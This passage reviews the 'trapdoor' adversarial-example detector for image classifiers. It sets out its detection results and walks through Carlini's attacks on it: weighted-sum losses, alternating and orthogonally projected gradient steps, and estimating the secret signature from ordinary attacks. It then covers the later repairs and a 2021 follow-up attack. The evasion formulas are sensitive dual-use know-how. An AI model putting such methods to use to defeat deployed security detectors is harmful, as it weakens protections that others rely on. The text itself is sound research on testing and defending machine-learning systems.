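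In a real network, planting a trapdoor changes weights that every image uses, so some natural weaknesses may disappear. Shan and colleagues found that adversarial examples computed on the original network succeeded at most 3 percent of the time on its trapdoored version. This shows that the old weaknesses moved or closed, but the new network has weaknesses of its own. Carlini's penalized attack found misclassified images that escaped the detector within the original budget of 8/255. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) describes a later attack that did the same on CIFAR-10, and Shan and colleagues confirmed that its images evaded their detector.

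### What a guarantee would require

A real guarantee would have to cover every point within the attacker's reach, including those that no known search visits. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and a budget $\epsilon$, it would state that

$$\text{if } \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon \text{ and } F_\theta(x')\neq y,\ \text{then the detector flags } x'.$$

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) includes this condition in its definition of robust detection. The definition also requires the system to classify the unchanged image correctly, because otherwise a detector that rejected everything would qualify.

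Tramèr proves that this is a very demanding standard. A detector that meets it for changes up to $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes up to $\epsilon/2$ without rejecting anything. The classifier keeps the label of any input the detector accepts, and for a rejected input it searches within $\epsilon/2$ for one the detector accepts and uses that label instead. The search always succeeds because the original image is one such input. The input it finds lies within $\epsilon/2+\epsilon/2=\epsilon$ of the original, where the detector accepts only correctly labeled inputs. The search is far too slow in practice, but it needs no extra training data, and lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than lack of computing power.

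Tramèr used this as a quick test of plausibility on 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. This was mainly because most of their designers had tested fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered all attacks.

The trapdoor defense was not among the 14, but Tramèr's bound can be applied to it too. For the CIFAR-10 network with every label protected, the bound starts at 100 percent and subtracts the ordinary error rate (13.1 percent), the false positive rate (5 percent) and the share of missed attacks (2.7 percent for the worst of the four attacks limited to 8/255), which leaves about 79 percent. If that miss rate held for every attack of that size, the bound would imply a classifier with 79 percent accuracy against any change of up to 4/255. That would equal the best result from adversarial training that Tramèr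 could cite in 2021, even though the network is small and had only ordinary training with some faint squares added. This doesn't refute the measurements, but it is a good reason not to treat them as a worst case.

Some detectors do come with a proof. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) presents a way to train a network so that the defender can often certify that no change within the budget alters an input's label. The defender flags any input without such a certificate. If an attacker has changed an image's label with a change within the budget, the original is within the budget of the new image and has a different label, so the new image cannot have a certificate. This argument does not depend on how the attacker searches. On MNIST, the method produced a network with a proven error below 5.8 percent against any attack that changes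 pixel values by up to a tenth of their range.

The proofs cover much less on harder images. The certified CIFAR-10 detector that Tramèr cites guarantees the right outcome on 37 percent of images at a budget of 8/255. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) achieves a better trade-off between proven robustness and ordinary accuracy by giving the network several "abstain" classes for suspicious inputs. The method needed a penalty in training to make the network use all of these classes.

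## How well did trapdoors catch the attacks they were first tested on?

The theorems leave open whether attacks follow the trapdoor, so the case for the defense rested on experiments. Shan and colleagues reported that, at a false positive rate of 5 percent, their detector caught at least 93.8 percent of attacks when the network had a trapdoor for one label, and at least 94 percent when it had one for every label. The attacker in these tests did not try to avoid the trapdoors.

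### The tasks and the attacks

The experiments used the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10, YouTube Face and GTSRB, a German benchmark with 43 kinds of traffic sign. The networks ranged from a four-layer model for digits to a model for faces with more than 25 million weights.

Shan and colleagues ran six attacks on each network:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel value by the full budget in a single step.
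- PGD took 100 steps of size 0.1 in the final paper.
- CW, named after Carlini and Wagner, minimizes the size of the change plus a weighted loss on the target label, and searches for the best weight.
- Elastic Net extends CW with a penalty on the sum of the absolute changes, which favors altering fewer pixel values.
- BPDA runs PGD with Athalye and colleagues' workaround for layers that have no usable gradient.
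- SPSA needs no gradients. It makes small random changes to the image and moves in directions that lower the loss.

All the attacks were targeted. Without the detector, nearly all of them succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, and about equally often on networks with and without trapdoors. In an early version of the paper, FGSM succeeded only about 20 percent of the time, so detecting it matters less.

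The six attacks are less varied than they look. BPDA works by replacing layers that block gradients, and a trapdoored network has none, so BPDA amounts to PGD. SPSA, too, is mainly useful against masked gradients. *Using Honeypots to Catch Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019), a preprint of the same work, describes BPDA as the strongest known attack, but that reputation came from its success against defenses that hide their gradients.

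### Detection rates

For the single-label tests, Shan and colleagues protected one label at a time and averaged the results over the labels. For faces they used a random sample of 100 labels. The tests with every label protected are harder, because the trapdoors can interfere with one another. The preprint gives these detection rates for them, in percent, at a false positive rate of 5 percent:

| Task | CW | Elastic Net | PGD | BPDA | SPSA | FGSM |
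|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.2 | 98.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GTSRB | 95.6 | 96.5 | 98.1 | 97.6 | 97.2 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.2 | 95.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| YouTube Face | 94.0 | 100 | 96.1 | 96.7 | 97.4 | 100 |

Some entries in the final paper differ by a few points. In every row, CW or Elastic Net has the lowest detection rate. Both search for the smallest change that flips the label, so they tend to stop just after it flips. PGD keeps lowering the loss until its steps run out, which probably takes it further into the trap.

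The detection rates also depend on the threshold and the configuration. Lowering the false positive rate from 5 to 2 percent reduced the lowest all-label detection rate from 94 to 88.3 percent, nearly doubling the largest share of missed attacks. In an early version of the paper, the lowest detection rate at 5 percent false positives was 87 percent, for SPSA on faces.

Trapdoors reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly. With every label protected, accuracy fell from 97.3 to 96.3 percent on traffic signs and by less on the other three tasks. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 87.3 to 86.9 percent.

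Adversarial examples might have resembled the trapdoor patterns anyway, so high detection rates alone would not show that the trapdoors had changed the attacks. Shan and colleagues therefore made the same comparison on networks without trapdoors. They put the pattern on images, recorded the resulting feature vectors, and measured how similar the feature vectors of harmless and adversarial images were to these. On the trapdoored traffic-sign network, the adversarial images were clearly more similar than the harmless ones, while the ordinary network showed no significant difference. This is good evidence that training a network with a trapdoor redirects attacks that don't account for it, and it is the claim the evaluation supports best.

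### Comparison with earlier detectors

Shan and colleagues compared trapdoors with three other detectors. Feature squeezing smooths an image and flags it if the network's output changes too much. MagNet flags images that look unlike clean ones and also tries to turn adversarial images back into harmless ones. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how an input's activations are spread relative to those of its neighbors. This measure often differs between harmless and adversarial images.

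In the preprint, which compares AUCs and leaves out MagNet, trapdoors did best in the worst case. Their lowest AUC across all tasks and attacks was 0.97, compared with 0.87 for LID and 0.66 for feature squeezing. Feature squeezing did very well against some attacks. On traffic signs, it reached 0.99 against CW, slightly above the trapdoors' 0.98, but only 0.69 against PGD. Part of that weakness may come from how Shan and colleagues set it up. They used its published implementation, and they acknowledged in an early version of their paper that the supplied smoothing filters did not suit some attacks on color images. Tuning the filters to each task might have improved the results.

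Some numbers in the final paper's comparison of detection rates are inconsistent. The printed average for feature squeezing on traffic signs is 90 percent, but its six entries average about 80. This error overstates feature squeezing's performance, so it doesn't inflate the trapdoors' lead. Shan and colleagues write that LID detects at least 72 percent of attacks, but one entry in their table is 67 percent. They ran MagNet at false positive rates between 4.7 and 7.9 percent and the others at 5 percent, so MagNet's detection rates aren't quite comparable with the rest.

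The larger problem is that every detector in the comparison faced attacks that weren't designed to evade it. MagNet and LID had both scored well against standard attacks, but other researchers had already defeated them with stronger or tailored ones. LID's case shows that an attacker may need to change very little.

CW's confidence setting controls how far the target label's score must exceed every other label's score for the attack to count as successful. At zero, the image only has to cross the decision boundary. Athalye and colleagues had found that LID misses high-confidence examples. Shan and colleagues confirmed this when they raised the setting from 0 to 50 and LID's detection rate fell below 2 percent on all four tasks.

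Trapdoors detected attacks better as the attacks' confidence setting rose. The detection rate stayed between 97 and 100 percent across settings from 0 to 100, and reached 100 percent above 80. Shan and colleagues suggest that high-confidence attacks are less likely to get stuck in small local minima and more likely to follow the strong shortcut that the trapdoor creates. That would also explain why CW at its default setting was among the harder attacks to catch. This helps defenders, because an attacker who pushes harder toward the target label becomes easier to detect. But raising the confidence setting only strengthens the push toward the target label, so the test does not cover an attacker who also pushes away from the trapdoor.

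### Where in the network to look

Shan and colleagues tried detecting CW attacks at other layers of the traffic-sign network besides the default one just before the softmax. Every layer after the first two convolutional layers gave a detection rate above 96.2 percent at a 5 percent false positive rate.

The detector can use a sample of neurons instead of a whole layer. When Shan and colleagues drew neurons at random from all layers except the first two, about 900, far fewer than a single convolutional layer contains, were enough to keep detection above 96 percent. In an early version, about 6 percent of the available neurons were enough. The trapdoor's influence is evidently spread widely through the network. The defender can therefore choose between different signatures, and Shan and colleagues hoped this would make it harder for attackers to predict which one was in use.

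### Can an attacker remove the trapdoor first?

An attacker who suspects a trapdoor could try to remove it from a copy of the network, search for adversarial examples on the cleaned copy, and submit them to the protected original. This works only if the examples transfer, meaning that they fool a network other than the one used to make them.

Shan and colleagues first tried pruning, which deletes seemingly redundant neurons in case the backdoor depends on them. This lowered the network's accuracy on normal inputs by more than 32 percent, and attacks computed on the pruned copy fooled the original less than 4.7 percent of the time.

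The researchers then ran Neural Cleanse, a backdoor detector that several of them had helped to build. For each label, it reconstructs a small pattern that makes the network assign other images to that label. It gives a warning if one label needs an unusually small pattern, which it measures as an anomaly index above 2. The networks with every label protected scored between 1.3 and 1.76, so they passed as clean. However, Neural Cleanse works by finding labels that differ from the rest, and its designers had acknowledged that it fails once more than 36 percent of labels have backdoors. The result is therefore little evidence of whether it would detect a single trapdoor. A low index also doesn't stop a skilled attacker, who by definition already knows that the trapdoors exist and might learn something from the reconstructed patterns.

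A third approach doesn't use the network's weights. The attacker sends the protected network many synthetic images, trains a substitute on the labels it returns, and attacks the substitute. On traffic signs with one protected label, the detector caught more than 95 percent of the resulting examples for each of the six attacks. Shan and colleagues conclude that the substitute inherits the trapdoor. To build a useful substitute, the attacker has to send the network images near the boundaries between labels, and the labels it returns there also reflect the trapdoor. This fits the proof's unproven assumption that the network responds to more than the complete pattern.

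Shan and colleagues next tested an attacker who knew the trapdoor exactly. They used that knowledge to retrain a copy of the network to ignore the pattern, a procedure called unlearning, which cut the trapdoor's success rate from 99 to about 2 percent. On traffic signs, the detector then caught only 7.42 percent of the adversarial examples computed on the retrained copy, hardly more than the 5 percent of harmless images it flags by mistake. But across the six attacks, only 0 to 6.7 percent of those examples worked on the protected network.

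In the test behind the 3 percent limit mentioned earlier, Shan and colleagues assumed that the attacker had obtained the original network from before trapdoor training. Examples from CW and Elastic Net never transferred on any of the three tasks in the published table. That makes sense because these attacks barely move an image across the boundary, so a slight shift in the boundary puts it back on the correct side.

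Shan and colleagues were surprised by this last result and called it definitive. It suggests that a clean copy is of little use for these six attacks. But targeted adversarial examples often transfer poorly between ordinary networks too, so the trapdoor may explain less of the low rates than it seems to. An attacker with the protected network's weights can also search for adversarial examples on that network directly, without needing to transfer them.

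### Can an attacker search around it?

The earlier versions of the paper describe three variations on the CW attack that do search the protected network directly. The published results are for traffic signs.

The first uses a smaller learning rate, which sets the length of each step. Shan and colleagues reasoned that a search with smaller steps might settle in a natural weakness that larger steps would skip. When they cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001, detection fell from 97.3 to 80.8 percent. Increasing the injection ratio from 10 to 30 percent brought detection back up to 92.3 percent. They also point out that an attack with smaller steps needs proportionally more of them, which eventually makes it too slow.

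The remedy works reasonably well against this attack, but the attacker still escaped detection almost one time in five without using any information about the trapdoor. The 10 percent ratio was also the preprint's default for traffic signs. Some natural weaknesses evidently remained, and a patient search could find them.

The second attack drops the preference for small changes. Ordinary CW penalizes all distortion, which draws it toward a compact trapdoor. The modified version penalizes only distortion beyond a threshold $R$:

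$$\min_{\epsilon}\;\max\left(\|\epsilon\|_p - R,\,0\right) + c\cdot \ell\left(F_\theta(x+\epsilon),\,y_t\right).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the attacker's change to the image, not the budget, and $c$ is the weight on the target label's loss. As $R$ rose from zero to infinity, where the size of the change no longer mattered, detection fell from 100 to 90.3 percent and the average size of the change rose from 0.05 to 0.53. Shan and colleagues concluded that the attacker gains little even from very large changes. Most of the gain came early, with detection already down to 91.9 percent when the average change was only 0.09. Allowing larger changes doesn't give the search a direction, so it is not surprising that most attempts still ended in the trap.

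The third attack does supply a direction. An oracle attacker, who knows the exact trapdoor, adds a penalty for resembling it:

$$\min_{\epsilon}\;\|\epsilon\|_p + c\cdot\left[\ell\left(F_\theta(x+\epsilon),\,y_t\right) + \alpha\,\cos\left(h_N(x+\epsilon),\,h_N(x+\Delta)\right)\right].$$

The function $h_N$ returns the activations of a chosen set of neurons, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the penalty. In this test the detector used a random subset of neurons, so the attacker had to guess which ones to include. Detection at a 5 percent false positive rate fell to 76.59 percent, while the changes became 6.3 times as large. Shan and colleagues considered this limited success for the strongest attacker they could imagine.

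Carlini later described the claim as an AUC of 0.76 against the strongest adaptive attacks. The earlier versions instead gave a detection rate of 76.59 percent at a false positive rate of 5 percent, which means about a quarter of the attacks got through. A detector with that detection rate would normally have an AUC of at least 0.86.

The detector could also catch fewer attacks than that figure suggests. As the example with two dips showed, a penalized search can fail because its weight is too small, even when an undetected adversarial example exists. The outcome also depends on the number of steps, their size and the starting point, all of which the defenders chose here. Carlini soon did far better with a loss of the same form, and could not explain why the defenders' attempt had failed.

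In the preprint's tests, also, only an attacker who has been told what the trapdoor is uses the penalty. A skilled attacker, who knows only that some trapdoor exists, supposedly has nothing to penalize. But if ordinary attacks on a protected network produce activations like the trapdoor's, as the main experiments suggest, this attacker could learn what to penalize by running a few attacks and looking at the activations.

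## How did the first tailored attacks avoid the trapdoors?

To get past a trapdoor, an attacker needs an image that fools the classifier but produces activations unlike the trapdoor's. In September 2020, Carlini found such images by slightly modifying standard attacks, first using the trapdoor signature and then without it.

Carlini had offered to test the defense with stronger attacks after CCS, a major computer security conference, accepted the paper by Shan and colleagues. They gave him their code two months before the planned publication. The code covered only CIFAR images at that stage and came with a trained network and its trapdoors. Carlini kept to their perturbation budget of 8/255.

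### A weighted sum of two goals

He began with the kind of penalty that he and Wagner had used against kernel density estimation in 2017. In the notation used so far, the attack looks for the image $x'$ that solves

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\;\ell(F_\theta(x'),y)-\lambda\,\cos\left(g(x'),S_\Delta\right).$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, so the first term grows as the network becomes less likely to give the right answer. The second term subtracts the similarity between the image's feature vector and the signature. (This is the untargeted form. A targeted attack would replace the first term with minus the loss on the target label.)

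Carlini tried values of $\lambda$ by hand and settled on 8, since 5 was too small and 10 too large. At this setting, a rise of 0.1 in similarity cancels a gain of 0.8 in the loss. A change that raises similarity by 0.1 therefore improves the attack's objective only if it also cuts the correct label's probability by more than 55 percent.

With 100 steps of size 0.1, this attack reduced the detector's AUC to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Shan and colleagues had reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against attacks that ignored the trapdoors. They list the same number and size of steps for PGD in their own tests, so a longer search doesn't explain the lower AUC.

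Shan and colleagues' own attack with a loss of this form had achieved much less, and Carlini could not explain why. Any of several differences between the two tests could explain the gap. Shan and colleagues attacked a traffic-sign network, and their detector read a random subset of neurons. Their loss also penalized the size of the change, so they had two weights to tune, whereas Carlini set a fixed limit on the change and had to tune only $\lambda$. A poorly chosen weight could also explain the gap, since only a narrow range of $\lambda$ worked in Carlini's attack.

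### Working on one goal at a time

In a weighted sum, progress on a goal still counts after the attack has met it. Suppose the correct label's probability has fallen to 5 percent, so the network already gives a wrong answer. Cutting that probability to 0.5 percent adds 2.3 to the loss. With $\lambda=8$, that gain outweighs a rise of up to 0.29 in similarity to the trapdoor, which could be enough for the defense to detect the image. If $\lambda$ is too large, however, the search ends on an image that looks nothing like the trapdoor but that the network still labels correctly.

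*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, which Carlini wrote with four Berkeley researchers in 2021, calls this problem perturbation waste. The attack uses part of its budget to satisfy one condition by a wide margin while the other condition still fails. Tuning $\lambda$ doesn't always solve it, because a neural network's loss surface is irregular. The weight that suits the start of a search may not suit the end, and in the worst case no constant value works throughout.

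Carlini's improved attack drops the weight and looks at the current label before each step:

$$x'\leftarrow\begin{cases}\Pi_\epsilon\left(x'+\eta\,u\right) & \text{if } F_\theta(x')=y,\\[2pt] \Pi_\epsilon\left(x'-\eta\,v\right) & \text{if } F_\theta(x')\neq y.\end{cases}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $u$ is the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the image, and $v$ is the gradient of the similarity to the signature. While the network gives the correct label, the attack takes classification steps, which raise the loss. Once the label is wrong, it takes detection steps, which lower the similarity. If a detection step makes the label correct again, the attack returns to classification steps.

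The two kinds of step often point in nearly opposite directions, so the attack spends much of its time undoing its own progress.

### Removing the part of a step that raises detection

Carlini's remedy was to change the classification step so that it leaves the similarity alone. A small step $s$ changes the similarity by approximately $s\cdot v$, so the attacker wants a step for which this product is zero. Subtracting a multiple of $v$ from the original step gives $s=u-cv$, and the condition becomes

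$$(u-cv)\cdot v=u\cdot v-c\,\|v\|^2=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}.$$

The new classification step is therefore

$$s=u-\frac{u\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v.$$

This is the standard projection of $u$ onto the directions perpendicular to $v$. It is the closest step to $u$ that leaves the similarity unchanged.

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, with $u=(3,4)$, $v=(2,1)$ and a step size of 0.01. Then $u\cdot v=10$ and $\|v\|^2=5$, so $c=2$ and the projected step is $(3,4)-2\times(2,1)=(-1,2)$. Its product with $v$ is $-2+2=0$, as intended. If the gradients stay the same over a few steps, each kind of step has the following effects:

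| Step | Change to the image | Change in loss | Change in similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classification step | (0.03, 0.04) | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Projected classification step | (−0.01, 0.02) | +0.05 | 0 |
| Detection step | (−0.02, −0.01) | −0.10 | −0.05 |

The projected step makes less progress on the loss, but later steps don't have to undo any of it. Suppose the attacker wants to lower the similarity by 0.05 without changing the loss. This takes seven plain steps (five for detection and two for classification) but only three projected steps (one for detection and two for classification). Both routes change the image by (−0.04, 0.03). This agrees with Carlini's remark that the two methods are equivalent if the attacker can take enough steps, and that projection helps when the number of steps is limited.

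The formula in his paper divides $u\cdot v$ by $\|u\|\,\|v\|$ instead of $\|v\|^2$, which is correct only if the two gradients have the same length. In the example, the printed formula gives $c=0.89$ and a step of about (1.21, 3.11), which still raises the similarity by 0.055, more than half as much as the plain step. He also writes that the step is at right angles to the classification gradient, but he must mean the detection gradient. These look like slips in the write-up, and they don't affect the results, which come from running the attack.

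Even with the correct projection, a step can change the similarity slightly because the gradient changes along the way. Clipping to the budget can also change it. If the first pixel value in the example is already at its lower limit, clipping removes that part of the step and leaves (0, 0.02), which raises the similarity by 0.02. The detection steps have to correct these errors.

The method also works only when the attacker can change more than one number. In the earlier example with two dips, the attacker could change only one, so every gradient lay along the same line and the projected step would have been zero. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so holding the similarity constant rules out one direction and leaves 3,071.

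Projection of this kind was already used to train networks that learn several tasks at once, where a step that helps one task can harm another. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) projects a gradient only when it conflicts with another task's. Carlini's rule always projects, so it loses the extra reduction in similarity when a classification step would have lowered it anyway. Yu and colleagues also show that their method can stall if the two gradients are exactly opposed, because projection then leaves nothing. They consider this unlikely in training, where each step uses a random sample of the data. An attack on a single image has no such randomness, but an attacker who gets stuck can start again from a slightly different image.

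The 2021 paper extends the idea by also projecting the detection steps, so that lowering the similarity doesn't undo the misclassification. In the example above, each detection step in Carlini's original version still reduces the loss by 0.10.

Alternating and projecting reduced the detector's AUC to 0.02. At a false positive rate of 10 percent, twice the rate Shan and colleagues used for their main results, the detector caught none of the attacks.

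An AUC of 0.02 means that in about 98 of 100 random pairs of one harmless image and one attack image, the harmless image looked more like the trapdoor. The attack overshot because it kept lowering the similarity after the label was wrong, with no stopping point. Flagging images with unusually low similarity would catch these attacks very well, but an attacker who expected that could stop lowering the similarity once it reached a typical value for harmless images.

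### Two and a half hours on record

Carlini (2020) recorded his screen from the moment he opened the code. He published the whole session in *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples*, with a commentary he added a few days later.

He spent the first 26 minutes on setup and then wrote an ordinary PGD attack. After 44 minutes, its results matched those in the defenders' paper. He ran this attack to check his own code, but the match is also some independent confirmation that the detector worked as described against an attack not designed to evade it.

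At 59 minutes he began adjusting the loss function, and 13 minutes later the AUC was down to 0.40. He confirmed this by running the adversarial examples through a fresh copy of the defense. He then rewrote the attack so that it optimized for one goal at a time, depending on whether the image already fooled the classifier or the detector. That took longer, and the AUC fell to 0.25 at 116 minutes. Some further refinements made no difference, so he changed a few settings and ran the attack for longer. The final AUC, at 142 minutes, was 0.017.

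These figures differ slightly from the 0.46 and 0.02 in the paper. The 0.02 differs only because of rounding. The 0.46 probably differs because the recording shows a run from when Carlini was still adjusting the loss, while the paper describes a fixed setting with $\lambda=8$ and 100 steps. The paper has no figure corresponding to the 0.25, which was an intermediate result on the way to the final attack.

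The recording also shows that Carlini needed more time to set up and check an ordinary attack than to adapt it to beat the trapdoor detector. He describes two and a half hours as typical for breaking a defense of this kind. However, he was unusually experienced at breaking such defenses, and he had the defenders' code and a trained network.

### Attacking without the signature

So far the attacker has needed $S_\Delta$, which the defender is supposed to keep secret. Carlini got around this by estimating the signature as

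$$\tilde S=\mathbb{E}_x\left[g(A(x))\right],$$

where $A$ is an ordinary attack. The attacker takes a collection of images, runs PGD on each toward the protected label, computes the feature vectors of the results, and averages them. The tailored attack then proceeds as before, with $\tilde S$ in place of $S_\Delta$. If every label has its own trapdoor, the attacker can compute a separate average for each one.

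The estimate works because the detector can catch ordinary attacks only if their feature vectors point roughly the same way as the signature, and then their average does too. If every adversarial feature vector is scaled to length 1 and their average cosine similarity to the signature is $c$, the averaged vector extends a distance $c$ in the direction of the signature. An average of vectors of length 1 can't be longer than 1, so the averaged vector's cosine similarity to the signature is at least $c$.

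In practice it should be considerably higher. Whatever is peculiar to each image tends to cancel in the average, just as it does when the defender computes the real signature. Suppose $c$ is only 0.44, the average similarity of attacks to trapdoored images in the face recognizer with one protected label. If the remaining parts of the vectors point in unrelated directions, averaging 100 of them gives an estimate with a cosine similarity of about

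$$\frac{0.44}{\sqrt{0.44^2+(1-0.44^2)/100}}\approx 0.98$$

to the true signature. An image whose features are at right angles to this estimate can have a similarity of at most 0.20 to the real one. That is below the threshold of 0.3 that would separate typical harmless images from typical attacks in that network. The remaining parts won't be wholly unrelated, because all the attacks aim for the same label, so a real estimate would be somewhat worse.

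The more closely ordinary attacks match the signature, the easier they are to detect, but the easier it also is to estimate the signature from them. If they matched it so poorly that their average revealed nothing, the detector would have little evidence to use. Keeping the signature on a separate, secure machine doesn't help, because the attacker reconstructs it from the model's weights.

It also undermines the plan to replace the trapdoor after a leak, because an attacker who can read the new network's weights can run ordinary attacks on it and estimate the new signature in the same way. A skilled attacker then differs from an oracle attacker mostly in how accurately they know the signature.

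Carlini says this version of the attack also breaks the defense but gives no separate AUC for it. He also argues, as described earlier, that an attacker who chooses at random between two adversarial examples with feature vectors at right angles gets caught at most half the time.

That limit fails when the detector's threshold is low, but an attacker with more examples can restore a similar one. If $k$ feature vectors are at right angles to one another, the squares of their cosine similarities to any signature add up to at most 1, so a detector with threshold $\tau$ flags fewer than $1/\tau^2$ vectors. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags at most three, so an attacker who chooses at random among ten gets caught at most 30 percent of the time.

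But even two such examples may be difficult to find. In a layer that sets negative values to zero, two feature vectors are at right angles only if no neuron is active in both, yet both must lead the network to the same label. Carlini offers the argument as a hypothetical and doesn't produce such a pair. His measured results don't depend on this argument and are stronger evidence against the defense.

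### How the defenders responded

Shan and colleagues reported Carlini's successful attacks in their own paper, in a subsection with his name in its title. To make room, they moved out two of their earlier tests, the one with smaller steps and the one that tolerated larger changes. They posted the revised version on September 28, 2020, thirteen days after the date on Carlini's recording.

The paper calls Carlini's attack with the signature the "oracle signature attack". The attacker knows the true signature and searches for adversarial examples that are far from it. The paper calls Carlini's attack without the signature the "vault attack". Here the attacker estimates the signature from ordinary adversarial examples. Carlini's short write-up doesn't use either name.

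The oracle signature attack succeeded nearly 90 percent of the time against the base version of the defense, which has one trapdoor per label and a signature that uses every neuron in the chosen layer. This figure isn't directly comparable with Carlini's AUC of 0.02, because an attack counts as successful only if it both fools the classifier and escapes the detector, whereas the AUC describes only the detector's scores. Shan and colleagues report that the vault attack is caught more often because the estimated signature contains errors, but they expect an attacker could reduce these errors with some effort. They conclude that both attacks "effectively break" the base design.

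They also point out that the attacks used far more computing power than usual, running for as many as 10,000 steps. They consider this reasonable for a real attacker and don't count the extra computation as protection. Much of the damage took far less, since Carlini's weighted sum had already pushed the detector below random guessing in 100 steps.

The paper's conclusion acknowledges that the two attacks reveal "significant vulnerabilities", but still describes trapdoors as robust against several other strong adaptive attacks, such as black-box attacks and unlearning. Those attacks failed, but neither involves an attacker who leaves the trapdoor in place and deliberately searches around it.

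Shan and colleagues also amended the defense by adding random neuron selection and several trapdoors per label. Carlini did not analyze the amended version and called it an open question whether a stronger attack could evade it.

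## Did random signatures and extra trapdoors repair the defense?

The repairs helped on handwritten digits but did not make the defense reliable. Shan and colleagues added two repairs to the final version of their paper after Carlini broke the basic design. In their MNIST tests, comparing only a small random sample of neurons cut the success rate of an attacker who knew the signature from nearly 90 percent to about 40 percent. The next year, a refined attack succeeded every time against a CIFAR-10 version that also sampled neurons, with the detector set to the usual 5 percent false positive rate.

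### The two repairs

In the first repair, the detector compares a random subset of the activations, as small as 5 percent, with the matching entries of the signature. The defender already has the full signature, so switching to a new subset requires no retraining, only a new threshold. Shan and colleagues suggest switching often and unpredictably. They reasoned that attacks probably avoid a trapdoor greedily, so including or leaving out a few neurons could change the result considerably.

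The second repair is to plant several trapdoors for each label, each with its own pattern and signature. These cover more of the feature space, which should leave an attacker less room to avoid them. Shan and colleagues also suspected that extra trapdoors would remove some of the network's natural adversarial examples. They likened this effect to randomized smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, but they did not test the idea separately.

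Extra trapdoors make false positives harder to control. If the detector flags any image that resembles one of a label's signatures, each added signature gives a harmless image another chance to be flagged. Suppose a label has five trapdoors that rarely react to the same harmless image. To keep the total false positive rate at 5 percent, the defender can allow each trapdoor a rate of only about 1 percent, so every threshold has to be higher.

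### Results on handwritten digits

Shan and colleagues tested both repairs on MNIST networks with every label protected. They trained five networks for each number of trapdoors because the random placement of the patterns affects the outcome. For every result, they ran ten attacks on each network. They assumed the attacker knows how many trapdoors each label has.

The 40 percent figure comes from the oracle signature attack, in which the attacker knows the true signatures, against a detector that samples 5 percent of the neurons. Adding more trapdoors had only a slight effect, which Shan and colleagues say is because the attacker knew how many there were.

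The vault attack has to estimate the signatures, which is harder when each label has several trapdoors. Ordinary attacks on different images may end in different trapdoors, so averaging their feature vectors would mix the signatures. Shan and colleagues therefore had the attacker sort the feature vectors of many ordinary attacks into clusters, one for each trapdoor, and estimate a signature from each cluster. The attacker then searched for an image that reached the target label and whose feature vector was far from all the estimates.

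Extra trapdoors again brought only small benefits by themselves, but combined with 5 percent sampling they pushed the vault attack's success below 40 percent.

If each attack used one image, each result comes from 50 attempts, and a success rate of 40 percent means 20 successes. The true rate could then plausibly be anywhere from about 28 to 54 percent. A fall from 90 percent is much too large to be due to chance, but a difference of a few points between two settings could easily be. Shan and colleagues call the results preliminary and say they ran out of time to explore the repairs.

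There is also a geometric reason to expect little protection from extra trapdoors. Holding one similarity constant during a small step rules out only one direction of change, so ten trapdoors rule out at most ten of the 784 directions in an MNIST image. The perturbation budget still limits how far the attacker can move in the remaining directions.

### What a random subset measures

The second-to-last layer of the MNIST network has 512 neurons, so a 5 percent sample contains about 26. Even over a random subset this small, the similarity is usually close to the similarity over the whole layer.

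Suppose every neuron is either off or has the value 1, and the signature and an attack image each have 256 active neurons. Their cosine similarity is then the number of neurons active in both, divided by 256. If 64 neurons are active in both, it is 0.25. A random sample of 26 neurons should contain about 13 that are active in the signature, 13 that are active in the image, and 3.25 that are active in both. The similarity over the sample is therefore about $3.25/13$, or 0.25 again.

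The exact value varies from draw to draw, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. If the full similarity varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.2, its correlation with the sampled similarity is roughly

$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{0.2^2+0.11^2}}\approx 0.88.$$

So an attacker who lowers the full similarity will usually lower the sampled one too, even without knowing which neurons the detector reads. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would flag the image in the example in only about one draw in a hundred, and an image with a full similarity of 0.45 in about a third of draws. Sampling is most useful against attacks that stop just below the threshold, and an attacker can respond by lowering the similarity further. The same random variation affects harmless images, so the defender may have to raise the threshold to keep the false positive rate from rising.

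This calculation doesn't explain why sampling helped so much on MNIST, probably because it assumes that the attack lowers the similarity by changing many neurons. A search that uses only the full similarity doesn't require this. For example, an attack image could have exactly the same 256 active neurons as the signature, plus one other neuron with the value 62. That neuron lengthens the feature vector enough to make the full similarity 0.25 again. But a 5 percent sample leaves it out about 95 percent of the time, and the similarity over the sampled neurons is then 1, so the detector would catch the image in nearly every draw.

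Real attacks presumably fall between these two cases. Shan and colleagues were counting on the second, but an attacker who expects sampling can avoid it by lowering the average similarity over many random subsets. That average is about 0.95 for the image with one very active neuron, so the attacker's search would continue until it had changed many neurons.

### A stronger attack on the sampled version

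In their 2021 paper with Carlini, *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Oliver Bryniarski and three other Berkeley researchers tested a version of the defense that used neuron sampling. They first asked why attacks on detectors so often fail even when an undetected adversarial example exists.

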